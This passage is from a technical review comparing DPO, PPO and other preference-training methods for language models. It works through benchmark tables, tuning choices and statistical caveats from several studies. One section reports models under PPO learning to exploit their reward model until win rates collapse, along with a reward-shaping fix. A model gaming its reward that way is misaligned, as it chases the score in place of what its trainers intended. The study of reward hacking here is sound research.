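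The tie could disappear after adjusting for length if one method's answers are longer than the other's. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.6 for both methods, the prompts are equally hard, and PPO's answers are longer than Davinci003's by one standard deviation while DPO's are longer by half of one. Both methods win 46.8% of comparisons, which corresponds to an input of $-0.13$ to $\sigma$. Length contributes 0.46 to PPO's score and 0.28 to DPO's. Without those contributions, PPO's win rate would be about 36% and DPO's about 40%. If the two lengths were swapped, PPO would lead by the same amount.

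## Comparisons on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers

OpenAI's models supplied the preferences in the AlpacaFarm runs where DPO and PPO tied. When people or an automatic check supplied them instead, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead, while Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead. Both teams also asked people to compare the two methods' answers. In each study, people preferred the winning method about 58% of the time, counting each tie as half a win for each method.

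### The three experiments in the DPO paper

| | Film reviews | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | GPT-2-large (0.8 billion parameters) | GPT-J (6 billion) | Pythia-2.8B |
| Who wrote the answers in the pairs | the SFT model | a similar SFT model | a large, unidentified model |
| Who ranked them | a sentiment classifier | people | people |
| PPO baseline | tuned, with four KL targets | same SFT model, little reported tuning | a downloaded model that did not work |
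| Judge | the same classifier | GPT-4 and people | GPT-4 |
| Result | DPO earned more reward at every KL distance | DPO 61%, PPO 57% | DPO about level with best-of-128 sampling |

In the film-review task, the model continued a review from its first two to eight tokens. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. The classifier marked the more positive continuation in each pair as chosen. This was the fairest test of PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues normalised its rewards and used batches of 1,024 samples, but DPO still did better. However, the task rewards only one simple property and the labels had no noise, which is very unlike human preferences.

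The summarisation data came from people comparing short summaries of Reddit posts. When both models always chose the most probable next token, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. With more random sampling, PPO's score could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. For PPO, they report trying several sampling temperatures but report no search over training settings. Türkoğlu (2026) still uses the 61% and 57% figures to compare the methods in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, but notes that the models were small and that the judge's prompt affected the scores.

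When GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, its choices depended heavily on the prompt. It chose DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. People chose DPO's 58% of the time, so the researchers used the second prompt for their main results. The human figure rests on 272 responses. If these were independent, its standard error would be about 3 points, so DPO probably beat this particular PPO model.

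Rafailov and colleagues also tested both Reddit-trained models on summarising news articles. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reported the opposite order in a similar transfer test, where PPO scored 8.5% and DPO scored 6.0%. Neither method transferred well in that test, since a supervised baseline scored 10.5%.

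The dialogue experiment has no working PPO baseline. It used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, about 170,000 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers downloaded a PPO model that others had trained on this data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. This substitute may be too weak, because PPO beat even best-of-1024 sampling in AlpacaFarm's tests with human labellers.

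GPT-4 judged two of these experiments but supplied no training data. The film-review and summary experiments were done "without a stronger teacher" even in the strictest sense, because people wrote the SFT examples and models like the one being trained wrote the pairs. In the dialogue experiment, Pythia-2.8B learned from answers written by a larger and probably stronger model, so it likely fails level 1. The original claim for DPO, unlike Zephyr's scores, therefore did not depend on distillation from GPT-4. The claim's weakness is that the researchers tuned PPO thoroughly only on the simplest task.

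### Safety training and the starting model

Xu and colleagues first compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. For each pair of answers, experts marked which was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. The researchers treated the more helpful answer as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer answer as the preferred one otherwise.

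They first trained Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca examples, which Davinci003 had written, so these runs don't meet level 3. They then scored the results with two models released with SafeRLHF, neither of which was used in training. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, the chat model released with the dataset. Lower harm scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe answers |
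|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| SFT on Alpaca, then DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| SFT on Alpaca, then PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| SFT on Alpaca and on safe answers, then DPO | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| SFT on Alpaca and on safe answers, then PPO | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

They attribute DPO's poor result in the second row to distribution shift, a mismatch between the answers in the pairs and those the model would write. To reduce it, they trained the SFT model further on SafeRLHF's safe answers and reran both methods. DPO's share of safe answers rose by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1, so they concluded that DPO is more sensitive to the shift.

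The table supports this less well than it seems to. PPO's safety score was already 99.5%, so it had almost no room to improve. On helpfulness, where it did have room, PPO gained 2.8 and DPO gained 2.6. The extra SFT also taught the model to give safe answers, which would raise DPO's safety score even if distribution shift had no effect.

A test on APPS, a set of programming problems, is more convincing. With the pretrained CodeLlama 13B as the reference model, DPO solved 0.24% of problems and PPO solved 13.8%. With an SFT version whose output was closer to the preference data, DPO rose to 12.8%, while PPO rose only to 15.1%.

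The choice of preference pairs also mattered. Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe, whose labels tend to be noisy or disputed, and then removed pairs in which both were safe.

| Pairs used | DPO: helpfulness, safe answers | PPO: helpfulness, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62, 71.8% | 1.69, 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46, 80.8% | 5.88, 92.6% |
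| Also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86, 95.8% | −8.04, 94.9% |

Each remaining pair in the last row has one safe and one unsafe answer, so a model can't learn about helpfulness from them. PPO's reward model scored only safety, and the policy often refused to answer. DPO did better than PPO in this row, but it had the advantage of starting from the SFT model trained on safe answers.

These details affect the paper's main SafeRLHF result. The DPO figures in its benchmark table (−2.86 and 95.8%) come from the bottom row, while the PPO figures (1.69 and 99.5%) come from the top row. DPO looks unhelpful there partly because the researchers had removed the pairs that teach helpfulness. PPO still scores higher in the first two rows, so it does have an advantage on this dataset, but the benchmark table doesn't compare the methods on the same data.

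### Iterative DPO

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to replace the answers in the pairs. In the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested, each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes new answers to the prompts.
2. A reward model, trained on preference data, picks the better answers.
3. DPO trains on these new pairs, with the latest model as the reference.

On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO raised the share of safe answers to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's. But its helpfulness score stayed near −3 through all four rounds, while PPO's reached 1.69. With the older Llama 1 7B, 100% of iterative DPO's answers were safe, compared with 98.6% of PPO's, but they were again much less helpful.

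Iterative DPO changes more than the source of the answers. Changing the reference model every round also weakens the KL penalty. If every round reached the ideal optimum for the same reward, the policy after $k$ rounds would be:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{k\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

After $k$ rounds, the policy is the one that a single round would reach with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore be equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.025$. Some of the gain in safety could come from letting the model move further from its starting point. One long run on fixed pairs with a smaller $\beta$ would have been a useful control. The method also needs a reward model and repeated sampling, which DPO was meant to avoid.

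### Human preferences in dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with both DPO and PPO, a direct comparison that the DPO paper did not make on this dataset. They scored answers with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project and used GPT-4 to compare them on 100 test prompts. They presented each pair to GPT-4 in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

| Method | OpenAssistant reward | Win / tie / loss against the SFT model | Win / tie / loss against the dataset's chosen answers |
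|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | | |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 / 31 / 16 | 55 / 21 / 24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 / 33 / 13 | 55 / 18 / 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 / 29 / 13 | 57 / 21 / 22 |

PPO and DPO differ clearly in reward model scores but only slightly in GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 chose PPO's response on 42 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in five. When GPT-4 compared PPO with iterative DPO, PPO won 36 and lost 28.

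Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45 to 29 over DPO, with 26 ties, and by 38 to 33 over iterative DPO. Four people judged each pair, which reduces the noise from individual verdicts, though GPT-4 agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Together, these results make it likely that PPO has a modest advantage in this setup.

Zeng and colleagues give the same 42, 28 and 30 in their October 2026 overview. Their table's caption cites the paper by Xu and colleagues, so the figures come from the same 100-prompt test and add no new evidence. The overview also reprints that paper's three-answer counterexample. It concludes from this material that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in training after pretraining, but one small dialogue comparison is far too little evidence for that.

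### Programs checked by tests

PPO's largest lead over DPO was on code, where test cases show whether an answer is correct, so no stronger model is needed to rank answers and a judge's preference for long answers can't skew the results.

On APPS, Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used the tests to mark each one correct or incorrect. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five programs at the introductory, interview and competition levels.

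| CodeLlama size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

DPO made the model worse at every size. PPO did not help at 7B, but at 34B it more than doubled the share of competition problems solved. This may be because PPO can only reinforce correct programs that the model already sometimes produces, and a larger model produces more of them.

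CodeContests is a harder set of competition problems. For its standard score, 10@1k, a model may write 1,000 programs per problem, screen them with the public tests and submit ten to the hidden tests.

| Model | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B (DeepMind, 2022), with clustering | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B, SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B, DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
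| CodeLlama 34B, iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B, PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

The PPO model scored 22.4% on the test problems, compared with AlphaCode's 16.4%, even though it was smaller and wrote only Python, while AlphaCode used Python and C++. AlphaCode did slightly better on the validation problems, which makes PPO's lead less certain. PPO also improved on its own SFT model by 7 to 9 points on both sets, which is a more informative comparison.

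Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The model scored zero because, after one pass through the data, it wrote meaningless fragments of code. Likelihood displacement would explain this if the correct programs lost probability to text that isn't a working program, but the researchers did not measure how the probabilities changed.

### Did badly tuned PPO make DPO look good?

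Xu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons had underrated PPO, and they identify three settings that made a large difference. They added them one at a time to a PPO run with batches of 64:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
- Large batches, of 512 answers by default, give each update more examples to learn from.
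- A slowly updated reference model follows the model in training, as an exponential moving average of its weights, so the KL penalty does not hold the model so close to the SFT model.

| Settings | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS competition | CodeContests, at least one of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
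| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

An example shows why the first two settings matter for code. If 5% of sampled programs pass, a batch of 64 has about three passing programs, and the update depends heavily on which three they are. A batch of 512 has about 26. Without normalisation, each passing program has an advantage of roughly 9.5, against $-0.5$ for a failing one, so a few lucky samples can cause a very large update. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages to about 4.4 and $-0.2$.

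On introductory APPS problems, the untuned PPO run solved 18.0% and iterative DPO solved 34.2%. After tuning, PPO led by 10 points. So the suspicion that weak PPO runs had made DPO look better by comparison is well founded for code.

On HH-RLHF, though, PPO scored 0.706 without any of the three settings, well above DPO's 0.611, and adding all three raised its score by only 0.012. PPO's lead there doesn't depend on these settings, so omitting any of them can't explain why PPO did badly in other dialogue experiments, although another implementation fault might.

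*Back to Basics* (2024) gives more reason to distrust PPO baselines. It tested RLOO, a simpler online method with no value model, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. With four samples per prompt, RLOO's win rate was higher than PPO's by 10.3 points on Reddit summaries and by 14.5 and 32.1 points on HH-RLHF with two models. Either PPO was badly tuned in these runs or its value model hurts performance on this kind of task. In both cases, beating PPO isn't enough to show that a method beats reinforcement learning in general.

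DPO may also have been undertuned. Xu and colleagues searched over its batch size and tried three values of $\beta$, which made little difference. They kept the learning rate at $10^{-6}$, twice Zephyr's, and reported no search over it, although other DPO developers found it the most important setting.

### Test results as rewards and as pairs

The code comparison also gave the two methods different information. PPO used the test result for every program its model wrote, while DPO used preference pairs, which leave out much of the information in the test results.

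A DPO preference pair built from the model's own programs needs one that passes and one that fails. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, five samples will include a passing program only 23% of the time. PPO went through the problems 16 times during training, so even with one attempt each time and no improvement, it would find a passing program for such a problem 56% of the time.

When all five samples failed, the correct program in the pair came from the dataset. DPO then compared that program with an incorrect one the model had written, and could lower the loss by learning differences in style unrelated to correctness. On CodeContests, plain DPO did not use any of the model's own programs.

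Xu and colleagues point out that the tests label programs almost perfectly and that iterative DPO still failed. This rules out noisy labels as the explanation, but not discarded information or borrowed solutions. Their results show that PPO is the better choice for a developer with a reliable automatic check, but not how much of the difference comes from the loss. Measuring that would require a DPO run with as many fresh attempts as PPO and pairs made only from the model's own programs.

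The objection does not apply to HH-RLHF or SafeRLHF, where PPO had to learn its reward from human preferences. PPO's lead was smaller on HH-RLHF, and on SafeRLHF it varied with the choice of pairs.

### Later runs on human-labelled pairs

Other teams have since compared the methods on the same two human-labelled datasets, with mixed results. *MA-RLHF* (2024) trained Gemma-2B on both. PPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries but lost to it on HH-RLHF, the reverse of the best-known result for each dataset. The PPO run on summaries was probably sound, because it did about as well as RLOO. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* tested Pythia models of three sizes on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and found that PPO improved more than DPO as the model grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

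*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison, found PPO fragile. They used about 43,000 human-labelled pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Under ordinary PPO, three of the four models began to exploit the reward model, and Gemma2-9B's win rate against the SFT model eventually fell to zero. Only Qwen3-4B improved steadily. Fu, Zhao and colleagues describe DPO as already simple and effective on this kind of data.

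To fix this, they replaced the reward $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{SFT}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the score of an answer from the SFT model. The new reward never exceeds 1, so raising an already high score adds little. With this change, PPO beat DPO on Gemma2-2B and stayed stable on the other models. It hardly improved PPO's best checkpoint, but the main benefit was that the researchers no longer had to stop training at the right moment. The collapses may also have been partly due to the weak KL penalty, which was 0.005, compared with 0.1 in the runs by Xu and colleagues.

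In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the largest model in these comparisons. Three to five people compared the answers in most pairs, and the team removed pairs with too much disagreement, leaving 6,766 for training. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers on all three benchmarks, including Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena Hard | Answer length (characters) |
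|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, weighted by strength of preference | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0 | 2,200 |

PPO beat the better DPO variant by 5.7 points on Arena Hard. Its lead on AlpacaEval was slightly larger than one standard error, and the two tied on MT-Bench. PPO also used more human data, because its reward model was first trained on separate helpfulness ratings that DPO never used. Wang and colleagues also ran REINFORCE, an online method, with the same leave-one-out comparison as RLOO. It beat PPO by 26 points on Arena Hard with the same reward model. In this experiment, the choice between two reinforcement-learning algorithms mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

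The starting model can matter just as much. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on HH-RLHF and compared each with its original Instruct version. When DPO started from the Instruct version, it won 46.9% of decided comparisons for Qwen and 47.1% for Gemma, which is no improvement. When it started from a model already fine-tuned on the task with SFT, it won 82.0% and 54.2%. Most of that came from SFT, which alone reached 79.0% and 50.1%. A baseline called "direct reward", starting from the same SFT models, scored 73.8% and 75.9%, worse than DPO for Qwen but much better for Gemma.

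## Comparisons across datasets, model sizes and algorithms

Results so far differ on which method is better, but the experiments also used different models, data and tests. Ivison and colleagues compared the methods with the same model and tests, changing only the preference data. PPO's average score was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. PPO has compared less favourably with DPO in later benchmarks that used other models.

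### One model, five datasets

Ivison and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B. For each preference dataset, they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same data. They tested both copies on 11 benchmarks covering six skills: factuality, reasoning, truthfulness, coding, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six skill scores.

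| Preference data | Who ranked the answers | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | people | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | people | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

The SFT model scored 56.8 before any preference training.

PPO's lead over DPO does not seem to depend on GPT-4's rankings. It averages about 0.6 points on the three datasets that people ranked and 0.75 on the two that GPT-4 ranked, a small difference given that the lead ranges from 0.1 to 1.2 across the human-ranked datasets. If the two methods were equal, PPO would lead on all five datasets about 3% of the time, so the advantage is probably real for this model and these settings, though small.

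Neither method gained much over the SFT model on the human-ranked datasets, where DPO lost an average of 0.4 points and PPO gained 0.2. On the GPT-4-ranked datasets, DPO gained 2.9 points and PPO gained about 3.7.

GPT-4's rankings can't fully explain this, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. But Ivison and colleagues found in a separate analysis that GPT-4's rankings mattered more than the strength of those models.

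The starting model may also have had little left to learn from the human datasets. Most of Tülu 2's SFT examples came from OpenAI models, which could easily explain why a human preference between two mediocre answers added so little. This is unlikely to explain the gap between DPO and PPO, since both started from the same model. It does mean that none of these runs meets level 3 of "without a stronger teacher", whoever ranked the pairs.

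### DPO on AlpacaFarm's pairs

Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on a wider range of 14 datasets, including AlpacaFarm's preference pairs. DPO scored 56.2 with AlpacaFarm's human labels and 56.9 with its GPT-4 labels, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. In AlpacaFarm's own simulator, however, DPO had raised the win rate by 10 points.

These results are compatible because almost everything else differed between the experiments. A 7B model wrote AlpacaFarm's answers, and Tülu 2 13B could probably write better ones before DPO. Most of the 11 benchmarks also test knowledge and skills, whereas AlpacaFarm measured only which answer a judge preferred. Training on the GPT-4 labels scored 0.7 points higher than training on the human ones, but neither set improved the model meaningfully. DPO therefore failed this test with human rankings, but the ranked answers gave it little to learn from.

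### Where PPO's lead came from

Averaged over the five datasets, PPO led DPO by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning. DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness. Factuality and instruction following together contributed almost nothing to the overall gap.

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points therefore depends on which skills a developer counts. The lead would grow to 1.3 points without truthfulness, which was measured only with the TruthfulQA benchmark, and DPO would be about 0.3 points ahead if coding and safety were left out.

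PPO's strength in coding is consistent with the much larger lead that Xu and colleagues found on programming problems, although in this comparison PPO learned from a reward model trained on general preferences rather than from test cases. PPO also led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, one of the three instruction-following benchmarks, but that lead is harder to interpret because GPT-4 is the judge.

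### A larger reward model

A developer can enlarge PPO's reward model without changing the model being trained. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one, PPO's overall average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, and its score on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, rose from 53% to 58%.

Most of the overall gain came from GSM8K. It makes up half of the reasoning score, which is a sixth of the overall average, so a five-point gain on GSM8K raises the average by about 0.4. The other ten benchmarks together added only about 0.2. Ivison and colleagues also tried giving PPO extra unlabelled prompts. Mathematics prompts could improve mathematics scores further, but a broader mix did little to raise the overall average.

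Standard DPO can't benefit from a larger reward model, because its implicit reward comes from the model it is training. With the 70B reward model, PPO's lead on UltraFeedback grew from 1.2 to 1.8 points. But a 70B model scoring a 13B model's answers is a kind of stronger labeller, even if the preference pairs are the same. For a developer already training the largest available model, the 1.2-point lead is more relevant.

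### How a later survey described the result

UltraFeedback was the best of this study's five datasets for both methods, and PPO's lead over DPO was as large there as on any other dataset. DPO came closest to PPO on HH-RLHF, which improved the model by only about one point. Raheja and Pochhi cite the study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good, but these results do not support that.

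The survey also contrasts an 8% gain from better data with a 2.5% gain from using PPO instead of DPO. Both figures come from Ivison and colleagues, but they are maximum gains on different skills, 8% on instruction following and truthfulness and 2.5% on mathematics. On the overall average, DPO's scores range from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets, a spread of 6.3 points, while switching to PPO adds at most 1.2 points. Raheja and Pochhi's broader conclusion, that data matters more than the algorithm, is therefore right.

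Their own results table calls for caution because the source of its PPO score is unclear. The table lists length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B of 28.4% with PPO and 25.1% with DPO, but the only citation beside the PPO result is the 2022 InstructGPT paper, which is older than Llama 3.

### The same comparison on a newer model

Ai2, the institute behind Tülu 2, repeated the comparison while developing Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports runs on UltraFeedback that started from an early SFT version of the model.

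| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.7 |
| DPO | 55.2 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.0325$ | 54.5 |
| PPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO, worst of six settings | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO, best of six settings | 57.3 |

UltraFeedback, which had added four to five points to Tülu 2 13B, now added nothing with either standard method. One likely reason is that the starting model was already too strong to learn from this data. Ai2's researchers suggest this for their 70B model, since weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's answers. Replacing UltraFeedback with their own best mix of preference data improved DPO's results by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B.

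Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's shift by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\, s(x,y_c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\, s(x,y_r)\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $s$ is the log-ratio between the model and the reference, as before. Dividing by $|y|$ means that a long answer no longer gets a larger shift just because it has more tokens. It also explains why the best run used $\beta = 5$, which for a 200-token answer is equivalent to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.025.

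Training settings mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. At the same $\beta$ and learning rate, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4 after three passes over the data and 57.3 after one. This 3.9-point difference is more than three times PPO's largest lead in the earlier study. Tuning one method a little more than the other could easily produce a gap of one or two points in either direction.

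Later in development, the team ran a more careful test in which PPO used the same prompts as DPO and a reward model trained on DPO's preference data. PPO's average was slightly below DPO's. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledge that more work might have improved PPO. But PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. They chose DPO for learning from preferences and kept PPO for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

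### Does the gap change with model size?

Ivison and colleagues used a single family of models, so their study can't show how size affects the result. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. Each model generated the answers in its own preference pairs, while SFT used the dataset's solutions. For online reinforcement learning, Li used SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, with four sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty. The main comparison omits PPO, although Li's software includes it.

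| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | not run |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | not run |

At 0.5B, DPO and SGRPO are too close to tell apart. With 1,319 test problems, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.8 points. At 1.5B, SGRPO leads by 8.9 points, more than four standard errors. Li's explanation is that the larger model produces enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce, which also fits Xu and colleagues' code results.

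Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, however, and Li did not run online reinforcement learning at 3B or 7B because it needed a second GPU. The result also depends heavily on the GRPO variant. At 1.5B, two other variants scored 39.6% and 5.2%, both below DPO, so a comparison using only those two would have favoured offline training.

At 1.5B, even SFT on the dataset's solutions, another offline method, beat DPO by 5.3 points. Li used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for every method. This removes one difference between the runs, but that rate may not have been the best one for each method.

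### What the GSM8K scores measured

The strange drop at 3B is mostly due to formatting. Li counted an answer only if it followed the required format exactly. Under a more lenient check that accepts the number anywhere in the output, the 3B model solved 62.9% of problems before training, 44.3% after SFT and 42.9% after DPO. Both methods therefore improved the formatting but made the model worse at getting the right number.

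Formatting also affects Li's main finding, that the ranking of methods reverses with size. The clearest example is SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B, where it scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. With lenient scoring at 7B, SimPO fell to fourth, with 81.0% to DPO's 85.0%. Part of the reversal holds under either kind of scoring, since SFT was still the strongest offline method at 1.5B and the weakest at 7B.

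Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. That is a spread of 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these results can't reliably rank the methods. On three tests of general reasoning and common sense, every method stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's average.

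Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task a model is trained on. That fairly describes these runs, but every model was trained only on grade-school mathematics. The small spread on MATH shows that no method's advantage carried over to harder problems, but DPO and SGRPO might still differ if they were trained on MATH problems too. The comparison also lacks a MATH score for the untrained model, so it may be that none of the methods changed performance on MATH.

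### Repeated runs that were not repeats

A software fault made Li's first results look more precise than they were. Researchers repeat a run with different random seeds to see how much the score varies by chance. In Li's software, the seed never reached the component that shuffles the training examples, so runs with different seeds were almost all identical. For example, the 1.5B model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% on every seed.

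After fixing the fault, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure. SimPO's average fell by 4.8 points. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, and SGRPO's lead over DPO grew from 6.8 to 8.9 points. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

Li did not rerun the 7B models, so the standard deviations of zero reported for some of them come from the fault and don't measure reliability. If changing the seed can move a score by two to four points, as in the new runs, then a one-point lead from a single pair of runs is weak evidence in other comparisons too. Averages over 11 benchmarks should vary less than scores on a single mathematics test, but PPO's leads of 0.1 and 0.3 points on two of Ivison and colleagues' datasets could still be due to chance.

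In a separate experiment with 100 runs, Li compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss at 1.5B parameters. None was significantly better than plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss helps very little, but the experiment was too small to establish that. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five seeds. A variant equally sensitive to the seed would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the test, and the best variant led by 4.1.

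### Eighteen algorithms with equal tuning

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned each algorithm separately, with the same computing budget for all. They ran more than 3,500 training runs at Google Research, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The abstract gives the number of algorithms as seventeen, the introduction says sixteen, and the results cover eighteen. (*Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a workshop paper that appears to be an earlier version, had sixteen.)

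The experiment used Reddit summarisation and HH-RLHF. A Gemma model trained on human rankings provided the rewards, and Gemma models also judged the results. The experiment did not use GPT-4, so it is one of the cleaner tests of the algorithms without a stronger teacher.

The scores below are win rates against the SFT model, first with a 2B judge and then with a 7B judge.

| Method | Summaries, 2B | HH-RLHF, 2B | Summaries, 7B | HH-RLHF, 7B |
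|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| DPO, online | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |

An online version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training, beat PPO by 8 to 11 points in every column. The benchmark therefore compares ways of learning from fresh answers and does not test DPO on a fixed dataset. The next section covers how much the fresh answers contribute.

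PPO averages 57% over the four columns, compared with 67% for DPO. GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline, which are also reinforcement-learning methods, average within about a point of DPO, so these experiments don't show reinforcement learning in general falling behind. *Back to Basics* had found much the same with RLOO.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO constrains the model in two ways, by clipping each update and by penalising distance from the SFT model. PPO may also have been incompletely tuned. They tried three learning rates, three strengths of KL penalty and three sampling temperatures for it, but did not vary the batch size or try advantage normalisation. Xu and colleagues had found that these made a difference on code but hardly any on HH-RLHF.

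The win rates are also imprecise. Each comparison used 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. Suppose the judge makes mistakes at random. A method that truly beats the SFT model on a share $w$ of prompts would then have a measured win rate of:

$$0.7\,w + 0.3\,(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4\,w$$

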